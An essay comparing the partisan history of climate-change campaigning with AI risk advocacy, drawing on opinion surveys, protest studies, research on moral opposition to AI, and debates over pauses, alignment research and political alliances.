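In two 2011 polls of American swing states, Republicans and Democrats who had less education, or who said they knew little about climate change, held similar views on it. Among people with more education and knowledge, Democrats were more concerned and Republicans less so. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people seem to sort themselves by party only after they acquire information and learn where political leaders stand.

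Well-informed voters know where party leaders stand on climate change as well as some of the science. Suppose two Republicans have never studied the atmosphere, and only one follows the news. The one who does will have heard more about carbon dioxide, but she will also know that Gore wants to limit it and that her own party's leaders object. If she trusts those leaders, learning more can make her less concerned about climate change.

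*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives doubt the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the best predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no effect on their doubts about evolution. A general distrust of science would not easily explain that difference. Tesler also used changes over time, comparisons between countries and an experiment, and all three suggested that public opinion on warming responds to political rhetoric. Together they make his evidence stronger than the 2011 polls, which cannot show whether knowledge changed people's views or people with firm views sought out knowledge.

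These findings concern the general public and are a problem for campaigners who want to inform it. Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth* reached a large audience, but according to Heninger it left overall opinion unchanged. More Democrats became activists, and Republicans became more sceptical.

### Where sacred values and identity come in

Nobody measured protected values or identity fusion among environmentalists in the early 1990s, and the surveys of activists' attachment to Extinction Rebellion were done decades later in another country. The historical record can therefore show only whether the movement and its allies behaved like people who refused to compromise.

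The movement's own choices mostly didn't make climate change partisan. The Clinton administration compromised on the BTU tax, granting so many exemptions that little of the original plan was left. Working with Gore was an ordinary strategic choice, since he cared about the issue and was rising quickly in politics. The refusal to bind poor countries to emissions cuts at Kyoto more plausibly reflected a sacred value, because many people thought it unjust to ask those countries to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. But developing countries insisted on the exemption, so a negotiator with no strong feelings about justice might have accepted it to get a treaty.

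Heninger also blames mission creep, in which a movement gradually adds goals beyond its original one. Many American environmental groups now take liberal positions on other issues. The Sierra Club, for example, supports abortion rights. A member who feels these causes belong together might see dropping one to please conservatives as a betrayal. That would be close to a taboo trade-off, although a group might keep the same positions simply to hold its coalition together. The timing is also uncertain, since the reviewer points out that Heninger doesn't know how closely environmental groups were associated with social justice when the parties began to separate.

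Party leaders, money and strategy therefore explain the start of the split better than activists' sacred values do. Identity probably does more to sustain it, at least as much among ordinary voters as among activists. *Climate Change Denial and Skepticism* describes how denial has become part of some people's cultural, political and religious identities. Zhehao Wang of the University of Osaka and a co-author conclude, in a working paper using American county data from 1990 to 2024, that social pressure affects opinion on climate change much more than news does. A voter has little to gain from resisting that pressure, because her opinion will make no noticeable difference to the climate but may matter a good deal to her friends.

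### What disruptive protest does to opinion

The American partisan split was well under way before Extinction Rebellion existed, so road-blocking climate protesters could not have caused it, but they could still make such a split worse. In *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, Kenward and Brick (2024) studied public opinion around Extinction Rebellion's action in London in April 2019, when protesters blocked five major road junctions for ten days.

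In the study, 832 British adults answered a survey before the protests, 540 of them answered again during the protests, and 442 did so afterwards. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%. Concern about the environment rose slightly. After the protests, the average person was more concerned than about 56% of people had been before, and levels of concern did not become more spread out. Average support for the disruption did not change reliably, but people became more divided about it.

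The protests may not have caused the rise in concern. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary about the climate were also in the news that year, and people who learned of Extinction Rebellion during the protests did not become more concerned than people who didn't. Another poll gives better evidence that the protests raised concern. The share of people who named the environment as one of the country's three most important issues rose from about 17% just before the protests to about 27% just after.

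Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 people in the first hours of the protests, before most of them had seen any coverage. Some watched a BBC report, some watched a video by Extinction Rebellion and some read a *Daily Mail* article, while a comparison group watched an item about Shakespeare's house. The activists' video greatly increased support for the disruption, leaving its average viewer more supportive than about 73% of the comparison group. The BBC report had a smaller effect and the newspaper article had none. But the activists' video barely increased people's intentions to take part in activism, and none of the three made people more concerned about the environment.

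Participants' responses depended on whether they thought of themselves as environmentalists, but did not seem to depend on whether they were left-wing or right-wing. The activists' video may even have reduced concern among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. These comparisons were exploratory, so other researchers need to repeat them, but the results suggest that in Britain in 2019 a protest could divide people by their attachment to the cause without dividing them by party.

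Extinction Rebellion paid for the study, and Kenward took part in the protests, but Brick was not involved in them, and the researchers published most of their hypotheses and methods before analysing the data. The results come from a single action. Later in 2019, Extinction Rebellion disrupted trains at Canning Town in east London, mainly affecting poorer and ethnic minority Londoners. Kenward and Brick think this probably damaged the movement's popularity, and its growth slowed afterwards.

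Researchers have also studied the radical flank effect, which is how a radical group helps or harms the moderate groups that share its cause. Kenward and Brick describe experiments from 2022 in which Simpson and colleagues told people about a climate group with unpopular, disruptive tactics. Support for the moderate part of the movement rose, apparently because it looked more reasonable by comparison. Feinberg and colleagues found in 2020 that extreme protest gets attention but can reduce support for the protesters' cause. These findings can both be true if dislike of the radicals moves people towards the moderates in some cases and away from the whole movement in others.

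People seem less forgiving of extreme protest when they think ordinary politics is already making progress on the issue, and violence is especially likely to backfire. Preliminary research on British protests in 2022 found no backlash against the cause. These findings are limited evidence of how protest would affect opinion in the United States, where the parties already disagree about the climate.

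### Heninger's advice to AI safety

Heninger thinks the AI safety movement is about where climate campaigning was in the 1980s, and that the public has mostly not made up its mind. His most important advice is to build relationships with politicians and think tanks on both sides, and to keep trying after one side starts to lose interest. He also advises campaigners to avoid badly designed bills that are likely to fail, stay out of unrelated controversies and be honest about uncertainty. He warns against relying too heavily on one movement's history, and says broader research on social movements supports much of his advice.

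Most of this would be sensible even if industry was mainly responsible for the split over climate change, but working with both parties can alienate existing allies. In Washington State, the tax cuts that Yoram Bauman hoped would attract conservatives to his carbon tax helped to drive environmental groups away. Heninger could reply that by 2016 the parties had been moving apart for 25 years, and that Bauman was trying to build an alliance that environmentalists should have built in 1990.

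## Does opposition to AI show the same absolutism, group loyalty and partisanship?

A minority of Americans already have firm moral views about some uses of AI, according to *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 manuscript by the psychologists Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues. This can be true even if most people have yet to make up their minds about AI, as Heninger thinks. The psychologists asked people who opposed a use of AI whether benefits could change their minds, much as other researchers have asked about felling forests. The manuscript may still change, since the notes to a podcast, *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, list it as under review.

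The uses included art, chatbots and legal tools. The participants were members of the public, not people chosen for worrying that AI will cause a catastrophe. People who object to these uses may overlap very little with people who fear a catastrophe. An illustrator can think image generators are wrong but find talk of human extinction absurd, and a PauseAI member may be happy to draft leaflets with a chatbot.

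### What the moralization study found

The researchers first looked for moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained at least as much moral language as those about vaccines and genetically modified (GM) organisms, where psychologists have studied moral opposition for years. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But headlines show how journalists write about AI, and one about an ethical dispute may only report what the two sides said.

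Surveys of representative samples of Americans give better evidence of public opinion. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the use. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity and quantity insensitivity, and most also thought the use was wrong everywhere, which the researchers call universalism. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal work, but not for chatbots, the fourth use studied, so people don't seem to treat every use of AI alike.

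GM food provoked more absolute opposition than AI. *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a survey in which 64% of Americans opposed GM food, and 71% of those opponents, or 45% of the whole sample, wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits. For AI, the share would have been 44% even if every opponent of its least popular use had given the absolute answer. In his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, a later essay by his student Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), Inzlicht himself stresses that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

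The researchers also tested whether people's attitudes to different uses of AI had separate sources, and found that a single underlying factor, which they call AI moralization, fitted the answers best. So someone who morally objects to AI art is also likely to object to AI lawyers, although the two have little in common in practice. They conclude that people have a general moral feeling about AI and do not weigh the risks and benefits of each use separately.

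A single factor could also come from distrust of the companies that make AI, which would give someone the same reason to doubt all of their products, or from unease about new technology of any kind. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students at the University of Pennsylvania whether the government should restrict GM food, nuclear power and stem cell research "no matter how great" their benefits. Answers on the three technologies also formed a single factor, so a student who was absolute about GM food tended to be absolute about nuclear power too.

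Weeks earlier, the same students had rated their reactions to events like shaking a stranger's sweaty hand. Students who said such things made them feel "creeped out", which they understood as unease about a possible threat, were more likely to oppose the technologies absolutely. Nausea made no difference. The correlation with unease was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between students, so absolute answers must depend mostly on other things. But it does mean that unease about uncertain dangers can be part of the reason a person answers as someone with a protected value would.

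In the last part of the AI study, some participants returned 75 or 573 days after the survey for a task in which using AI would benefit them. Each additional standard deviation of moralization was associated with 42% less use of AI. If a participant with an average score had used AI for 50 tasks, someone who moralized it more than about five in six people would have used it for about 29.

This evidence shows that the survey answers were reflected in people's behaviour, about which the early research on protected values had no evidence. It doesn't show why people held back. Some of the moralizers may have expected the AI to make mistakes, or had less practice with it. Others may not have wanted to take part in something they thought wrong, like the people who would not buy shares in a company that destroys forests.

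### What "I would still oppose it" can mean

The question used for GM food is whether to ban it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it". Some opponents may not believe the premise, as may have happened when Tetlock asked about organ markets. For example, a man who has read about chatbots inventing court cases could say he would oppose AI lawyers however reliable they were, without believing they will ever be reliable. He might change his mind if several years of testing showed that they were.

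In a well-known experiment on moral reasoning, people read a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with contraception and without harm to anyone. Most people say it was wrong but struggle to explain why. Some psychologists take this as proof that people judge by feeling first and find reasons afterwards. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports three studies in which participants mostly didn't believe the story's claim that the act was harmless. Once the researchers accounted for those beliefs and for participants' moral standards, almost nobody had condemned the act without a reason.

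The published summaries of the AI study don't show how many opponents believed the premise, but the opponents' other answers give a partial check. Someone who only doubts that AI lawyers are reliable has no obvious reason to say that one case is as bad as a thousand, yet most opponents showed this quantity insensitivity. Universalism is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks a tool is dangerous will probably think it is dangerous in every country.

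The absolute answer is also very common among opponents of other technologies. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81% of American, 87% of German and 93% of French opponents were consequence-insensitive. When nearly every opponent picks the same answer, it may mean little more than "I'm firmly against this", as it probably did for the nine in ten students who said they would never let a company dump trash in a river.

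But the answer does seem informative. Inbar and colleagues found that consequence-insensitive opponents cared more about the issue than other opponents, were less willing to eat the food and were more willing to take part in activism against it. If AI is similar, people who campaign against AI art will be more absolute on average than people who merely dislike it. This may not apply to campaigners against catastrophic risk, whose cause is different and who may have come to it in a different way.

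People who moralized AI usually defended their view with practical arguments. The earlier version of the paper interpreted the results as support for the idea that moral attitudes come first and people find reasons later. That may be true of many participants, but a survey can't show which came first. People who have several sincere reasons also look as if they are making excuses. Suppose a teacher opposes chatbots in class because pupils cheat with them. When a colleague tells her about a reliable way to catch cheats, she replies that chatbots make errors and that children need to learn to write for themselves. She may be looking for new arguments, or she may have had all three objections from the start.

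Research on weapons has a similar problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking whether people agree, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that identifying people whose opposition depends on results would require different questions, ones that vary factors such as civilian harm and the weapons' effectiveness. A respondent who agrees that such weapons are morally unacceptable because she expects them to kill the wrong people would score as principled, even though better weapons might change her mind.

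### Can risk and benefit explain what people accept?

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, reached a conclusion that at first seems to conflict with the moralization study. They asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from drafting office emails to setting criminal sentences. Each participant considered twelve. For each, they ticked any of five descriptions that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7.

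The researchers then predicted the average rating of each use from the share of people who had ticked each description. To avoid overstating the model's accuracy, they fitted it to 99 uses and predicted the hundredth, and repeated this for every use. The five descriptions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so people also seem to care about things that a cost-benefit analysis might leave out. For instance, 45% of participants thought that feeding an AI false data to make it biased would benefit someone, but 95% called it dishonest and its average rating was 1.5.

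Absolute opposition to AI is compatible with the finding that people's opinions closely follow perceived risks and benefits, because the two studies explain different things. Eriksson and colleagues explain why people accept one use more than another, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues explain why some people object to AI more than other people do.

A survey could find that average opinion follows perceived risks and benefits almost perfectly even if a sizeable minority ignores them. If nine people rate AI email drafting at 6 and AI sentencing at 3 because they think sentencing is riskier, and a tenth person hates all AI and gives both a 1, the averages are 5.5 and 2.8. The tenth person lowers both averages but only narrows the gap between them from 3 to 2.7, so perceived risk would still predict the gap well. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between uses accounted for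 only 37% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people, their particular reactions to particular uses, and chance.

The descriptions may also partly reflect opinions people already had, since someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" for that reason. As a strict check on this, the researchers averaged the descriptions from people who found each use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable, so that neither side's bias could dominate. The five descriptions then accounted for 46.6% of the differences, which is still a lot but about half the headline figure.

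The two sides largely agreed about which uses were riskiest (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20). This roughly fits Baron and Spranca's prediction that people with protected values deny that any trade-off exists, but it would also fit if opponents rejected a use because they honestly saw no good in it.

Participants rated letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons as the least acceptable use, with an average of 1.31. This item is the closest to what AI risk advocates worry about, and 94% of participants called it risky while only 8% saw any benefit. Anyone who weighs risks against benefits would reject such a use, so the rating can't show whether the objection is absolute. To find out, a researcher would have to describe a version with a large benefit and a small risk, which is hard to do convincingly with nuclear weapons.

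People with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, though the correlation was modest (0.22). Familiarity may reduce opposition, but it is equally possible that people who dislike AI avoid it, as the moralizers did in the behavioural task.

### The protest groups in late 2025

AI risk advocates have mostly worked out of public view. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, describes a newer wing that borrows from climate campaigning. It opens with OpenAI locking down its San Francisco offices because an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, had allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence, and few details were available at the time.

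One person's alleged threat is very weak evidence of what a group's other members believe, because any growing movement will attract some people in distress and some who are violent for reasons of their own. The groups' statements are not strong evidence either, since an organisation facing such an allegation would condemn violence whatever its members privately thought. A group's standing rules are more informative because they apply even when the group isn't under public scrutiny. PauseAI, unlike Stop AI and Extinction Rebellion, forbids its members to do anything illegal.

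The hunger strikes of 2025 involved more personal sacrifice than any other protests that Transformer describes. A handful of people in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India refused food to protest against the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Climate activists have gone on hunger strike to press governments, but these strikers targeted AI companies. Michael Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London.

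A hunger strike is the kind of sacrifice that Atran's devoted actors make, but Trazzi explained his mostly in terms of tactics. After finding a short, small PauseAI protest frustrating, he concluded that a company would ignore anyone who came for a day but notice someone who came every day and was "actually being annoying". He also cited Gandhi's fasts as an inspiration. Either a fused person or someone who had worked out what would get press coverage could have given this explanation.

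Such sacrifices were rare. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in 2024 that the group's protests were often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, turnout at protests is a poor measure of how strongly AI risk advocates feel. Someone who gives up a well-paid job at an AI lab and spends ten years drafting rules may be as committed as a protester.

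### How loyal are AI risk advocates to their side?

The surveys of AI attitudes described so far recruited members of the public and did not single out AI risk advocates. They therefore can't show how many advocates have a protected value against advanced AI, how strong their moral convictions are, or whether any are fused with their cause. Campaigners' public statements are the next best evidence, but they come from the few who talk to journalists or write online.

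The groups' demands differ in how absolute they sound. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, which would cover even a system that turned out to be safe, while PauseAI wants a halt that could end, at least in principle. But these demands may not reflect how absolute individual members' views are. A member of Stop AI might support a permanent ban because she thinks nobody could ever prove such a system safe, and a member of PauseAI might privately hope that the pause never ends.

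AI risk advocates also disagree about who is on their side. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys", though he thinks they are all in the same dangerous race. He says the climate movement learned decades ago not to trust industry. Safety researchers at those companies can reply that they have won computing power for their research, and that the industry is quick to criticise laboratories with weak safeguards.

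Climate campaigners rarely had to balance loyalty to their movement against loyalty to an employer, because few of them worked for oil companies. Loyalty to a movement is also clearer when its members agree on who their opponents are. An AI safety researcher at an AI company may feel attached to her employer, her colleagues in the field and the cause, and these loyalties can conflict. Having several loyalties could protect her from the pressure to conform that campaigners feel in a close-knit group, but attachment to her employer could also give her a personal reason to believe that her own company is one of the responsible ones.

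Some policy researchers keep their distance from protesters. The writer Anton Leicht, for example, worries that public protest makes serious AI safety organisations look like "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, says some people on the technical and policy side are "very rude and dismissive" about involving the public at all. These disagreements suggest that AI safety in late 2025 consisted of several groups with different habits, and that researchers would learn little about the rest by surveying one.

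### Has AI become a partisan issue?

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required some transparency from developers. President Trump later rescinded it. This might be an early sign of a partisan split, but new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders on all kinds of subjects.

Politicians on both the left and the right have expressed concern about AI. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an online essay addressed to people in AI safety, argues that AI safety is already starting to look left-wing. But in the discussion below the essay, its author lists Republicans who have expressed serious worries about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis, and points out that Trump called AI "scary" and "dangerous" in 2024. On the left, Bernie Sanders has been vocal about the risk to human survival.

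The essay's readers disagreed about where each political side stands on AI. One wrote that the left decided years ago not to use AI or help build it, and to regulate it as heavily as possible. The author replied that most people on the left see AI as a scam. The difference matters for safety because someone who thinks AI barely works has no reason to fear it will become too powerful. Another reader thought the usual left-right picture was too simple and expected the eventual split to be between nationalists and internationalists.

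These are impressions from people who follow the subject closely, and such people are often the first to sort themselves by party. To find out whether the wider public has divided, pollsters need to ask supporters of each party the same question over several years, as Gallup has done with global warming. High overall support doesn't show whether the parties agree. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that 72% of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI with laws and regulation in place, up from 62% in 2023. In a country with two parties of equal size, 72% support could mean 72% in each, or 92% in one and 52% in the other.

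Campaigners have noticed the danger of partisanship. De Simone says that a pause in developing AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks) is broadly popular with Americans, and that his group tries to appeal to both parties. He told Transformer that AI must avoid the polarization of climate change "at all costs". People use absolute language loosely, and nobody would take him to mean that he would do literally anything to prevent polarization.

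Large-scale political spending has begun sooner on AI than it did on climate change. In August 2025, a network of political fundraising groups called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It says it will support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose those without one, without mentioning a party. Fossil-fuel companies did not strongly favour Republicans at first either, so a partisan tilt may only become clear from where the money goes over several elections.

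### Should AI safety join forces with other opponents of AI?

Rogers thinks AI risk advocates could learn from the variety of the climate movement. Some climate groups try to change public opinion, while others buy shares in energy companies or campaign for green candidates. They disagree about a great deal, but they all want to slow and reverse warming. Opponents of AI have no such shared goal. Hollywood writers went on strike over how studios could use AI, local residents protest against data centres, and AI safety researchers write about machines that might escape human control. Rogers suggests these groups could meet regularly and look for a common aim.

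PauseAI US already welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they support its proposals. Leicht argues against building a broad movement, because he expects simplistic ideas to take over and lead it to push unworkable or misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, who was a climate activist before he moved to AI safety in 2021, fears that passionate people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm such an alliance. He gives the example of data centres' water use, where the two sides can't agree on the facts.

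*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues more narrowly that AI safety advocates have to engage in politics to get governments to regulate computing power and sign treaties, but should keep quiet in public about everything else, from immigration to the Middle East. In its example, an astronomer finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth but posts constantly about planning rules for housing, and people start to wonder how worried she really is. The essay also argues that safety organisations should stay out of party politics and win supporters on both the left and the right.

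The essay bases its warning on climate change, where it argues that activists who commented on every fashionable cause confirmed the suspicions of sceptical Republicans. It also says that industry spent decades presenting climate policy as left-wing. The history of the American partisan split over climate supports the second explanation more than the first. AI safety advocates may still be wise to stay on the subject. They would give up little except the pleasure of arguing about other causes, though the essay acknowledges that many people in AI safety enjoy arguing a great deal.

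The rule would allow an alliance with striking writers or the neighbours of a data centre, since both object to AI. One reader of the essay wanted to go further and join the left. The reader thought that people who worried about AI but disliked the left went to work for the laboratories, which then raced each other and the rest of the world. If these people had been part of the left, the reader argued, they would have distrusted the profit motive and opposed the companies from outside. The author replied that Republicans held power and would matter greatly even if they lost the next election, so a movement that expects dangerous AI within a few years can't wait for a friendlier government.

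The moralization study suggests a practical difficulty with a broad alliance. If many opponents of AI art or AI companions would object however safe these became, they would be dependable allies while the aim was to slow AI down. But the alliance might divide if a government offered to license systems that had passed strict safety tests. Advocates who worry mainly about catastrophe could see the law they had worked for as a victory, while their allies might oppose it as permission to do something wrong, which is how some environmentalists saw pollution credits.

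In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) worries that AI's strongest critics are not taking part in the discussion at all. Her surveys cover the public but not the companies, so we can't tell from them which side is more reluctant to talk. Critics who refuse to use AI may still be willing to negotiate over it, just as some groups that fought Washington State's carbon tax later supported a different carbon price.

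## Where does the comparison with AI risk advocacy hold, and where does it fail?

A movement that blocks a technology can do harm if the technology would have prevented something worse. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, raised this worry about AI in *Should GPT exist?* (2023). In his account, anti-nuclear activists tied reactors up in bureaucracy and drove up their cost, which led the world to burn more fossil fuel. He calls their certainty "as misplaced as it's possible to be", although he allows that the story may have another twist.

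*The Enemies of Progress* makes a more hostile version of the charge. It denounces anti-nuclear activists with "a pseudo-religious fervor" who would destroy a young scientific field over hypothetical disasters. The essay doesn't identify the movement until later, so the reader naturally thinks of AI at first.

Germany's experience supports part of Aaronson's charge, since coal replaced much of the electricity from working reactors that the country shut down. But many opponents of new reactors had practical objections about cost and delay, and regulation is only one reason Western reactors became so expensive.

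PauseAI's proposal also differs from the German policy because it would ban only general-purpose systems more powerful than today's, and almost all existing AI would stay legal. This is like refusing to license new reactors while the old ones keep running. People would lose few of the benefits they already have, though they might wait longer for a medicine that only a more capable system could discover.

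Advocates can also reply that AI's worst case differs from that of nuclear reactors. Suppose a society tries five new technologies, each with an independent 10% chance of going badly, so that there is a 41% chance that at least one does. If the failures resemble reactor accidents, people can repair the damage and enjoy the technologies that worked, but if any failure would kill everyone, the society has only a 59% chance of surviving. Someone could therefore welcome reactors and still want to stop advanced AI if she has good reason to think it could kill everyone.

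The effect of pausing an AI company, like that of closing a reactor, depends on what replaces it. A rival that carries on, perhaps in China, would play the role that coal played in Germany. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held new models back, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. The analysis concludes that restricting American companies' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, would lose the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it.

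*Notes from the other existential risk* warns AI safety advocates against writing China off. Climate campaigners long saw the country as a wrecker of agreements, yet it now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. The essay does not suggest trusting China without checks.

### Does safety research license a race?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Transformer reports a concern that AI companies could use this research for "safetywashing", a show of responsibility that lets them keep building more powerful systems. This concern resembles the fear of mitigation deterrence among opponents of geoengineering. The parallel is an inference, as it does not seem to appear in any published comparison of the two movements.

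Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues for doing the technical work inside a leading company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He argues that a careful company can develop safety methods that its rivals adopt, and that good practices attract staff its rivals also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He admits this strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

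The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Carbon capture is a closer match for alignment research than aerosols are, because successful alignment would make the dangerous system itself safe. But an inspector can measure how much carbon dioxide a power station captures, and nobody can yet measure the safety of an advanced AI system nearly as confidently. A company's claim to have solved alignment would therefore be harder to check.

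Advocates of a pause also need alignment research, whereas opponents of aerosols do not need aerosol research. PauseAI wants development to resume once people can build provably safe AI, and somebody has to find out how. An advocate who accepts that condition but opposes all alignment research would be opposing the work needed to end the pause. It makes more sense for her to object to companies that do the research while building the systems it is supposed to make safe.

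### Adapting to advanced AI

Societal adaptation means reducing the harm that AI does once it exists, whoever built it. A hospital might prepare to treat patients during a cyberattack, or a bank might stop accepting a familiar voice over the phone as proof of identity. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also hinder useful applications. They therefore propose adaptation as a complement to these controls.

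*Notes from the other existential risk* quotes their proposal and compares it with adaptation to climate change. The essay raises the possibility that people in AI safety shy away from the subject, as climate campaigners once did from adaptation. It gives no evidence of this, and researchers in the field have made the proposal openly.

Adaptation is also less useful against the dangers that worry these advocates most. A town can build a sea wall after its first flood, but nobody can adapt after an AI system has killed everyone. An advocate who worries mainly about extinction can therefore give adaptation a low priority without thinking it taboo. If she also opposed protecting hospitals from cyberattacks because doing so might make advanced AI seem acceptable, she would be closer to the climate campaigners who avoided talking about sea walls.

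### What would a delay cost?

Economists have published many estimates of the cost of cutting emissions. A limited search found no comparable estimate of the benefits the public would lose if advanced AI arrived later.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, argues that safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. This comparison mainly covers direct costs, such as researchers' salaries. The essay accepts that slowing AI would also mean giving up useful applications, and in a long pause that loss could matter far more than the salaries.

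Forecasters have estimated how long some measures would delay AI. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop better ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause. The group projects that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. It describes these figures as highly uncertain.

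Estimating the harm from the delay also requires knowing what AI would have achieved in that time. If AI would prevent two million deaths a year, a five-month delay would result in about 830,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. Since about eight billion people are alive, the delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.01 percentage points. Both the number of deaths AI would prevent and the effect of a delay on the risk are unknown, so any estimate of the harm should have a very wide range.

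The companies may lose less than the public. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories would take a financial hit, but the revenue they lost would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors. A slower race could suit some of the companies, because each new generation of models costs more to build.

### Testing a demand for a pause

Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would remove any chance of AI killing everyone, but would also delay new medicines, and 20 million people would die as a result. Priya and Martin both demand a pause when experts put that chance at 10%. After years of safety research, the estimate falls to 0.01%. Priya then drops her demand, but Martin still wants the pause.

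| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths without a pause | Priya | Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | Wants a pause | Wants a pause |
| 1% | 80 million | Wants a pause | Wants a pause |
| 0.1% | 8 million | Drops the demand | Wants a pause |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | Drops the demand | Wants a pause |

Priya is comparing the expected deaths on each side. She changes her mind at 0.25%, because 0.25% of eight billion people is 20 million.

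Martin seems to hold a protected value, but he may just be counting more people. If he values the whole human future at a trillion lives, a 0.01% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 100 million lives, five times the expected loss from the pause. He would then drop his demand if the chance fell below 0.002%.

He may also have understood the estimate differently. If each new model carries a separate 0.01% risk and companies build a thousand of them, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10%. Or he may not believe the estimate, particularly if it comes from a company that wants to sell the system. Engineers can check estimates of reactor risk against past accidents, but there are no past human extinctions to check a forecast against.

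Priya's answer doesn't prove that her value is finite either. She might hold an absolute rule against gambling with everyone's lives, and regard 0.01% as too small to count as gambling. A researcher could test this by making the benefits larger, so that a pause would result in 200 million deaths instead of 20 million. Someone who compares expected deaths would then drop the demand for a pause once the risk fell to 2.5%, while someone who follows a rule would keep the same threshold as before.

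The most useful question for Martin is whether he would still object if he believed the risk had disappeared and the public had agreed to go ahead. If he would, he objects to building such systems at all, so no safety research could satisfy him. Nobody seems to have asked AI risk advocates questions like this.

### What advocates say would end a pause

Most of the best-known demands are conditional. PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed its statement.

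PauseAI also discusses the danger of pausing for too long. It cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that all AI development could become taboo, so that people would never get its benefits and might suffer other disasters that AI could have prevented. PauseAI responds by saying in advance when development should resume, which is a sensible precaution against turning a temporary demand into a sacred value.

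Lifland describes a policy that depends even more openly on consequences. He and his colleagues want companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, they would want the companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing to China. Someone who considered this work absolutely forbidden would not accept a rival's refusal to stop as a reason to resume it.

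None of these conditions includes a number. "Provably safe", taken literally, would rule out even a 0.01% risk, and engineers can't prove that an aeroplane will never crash. An advocate could use the phrase loosely, or to set a standard she knows nobody will meet. The requirement for democratic control would also let Martin oppose a very safe system because the public had never agreed to it, much as a village can object to a uranium mine however safe the reactors are.

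Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, imagines people using a pause to ask, under democratic oversight, how much AI they should build. That question would remain even after researchers solved the safety problem. Stop AI demands a permanent ban, which leaves no room for a change of policy.

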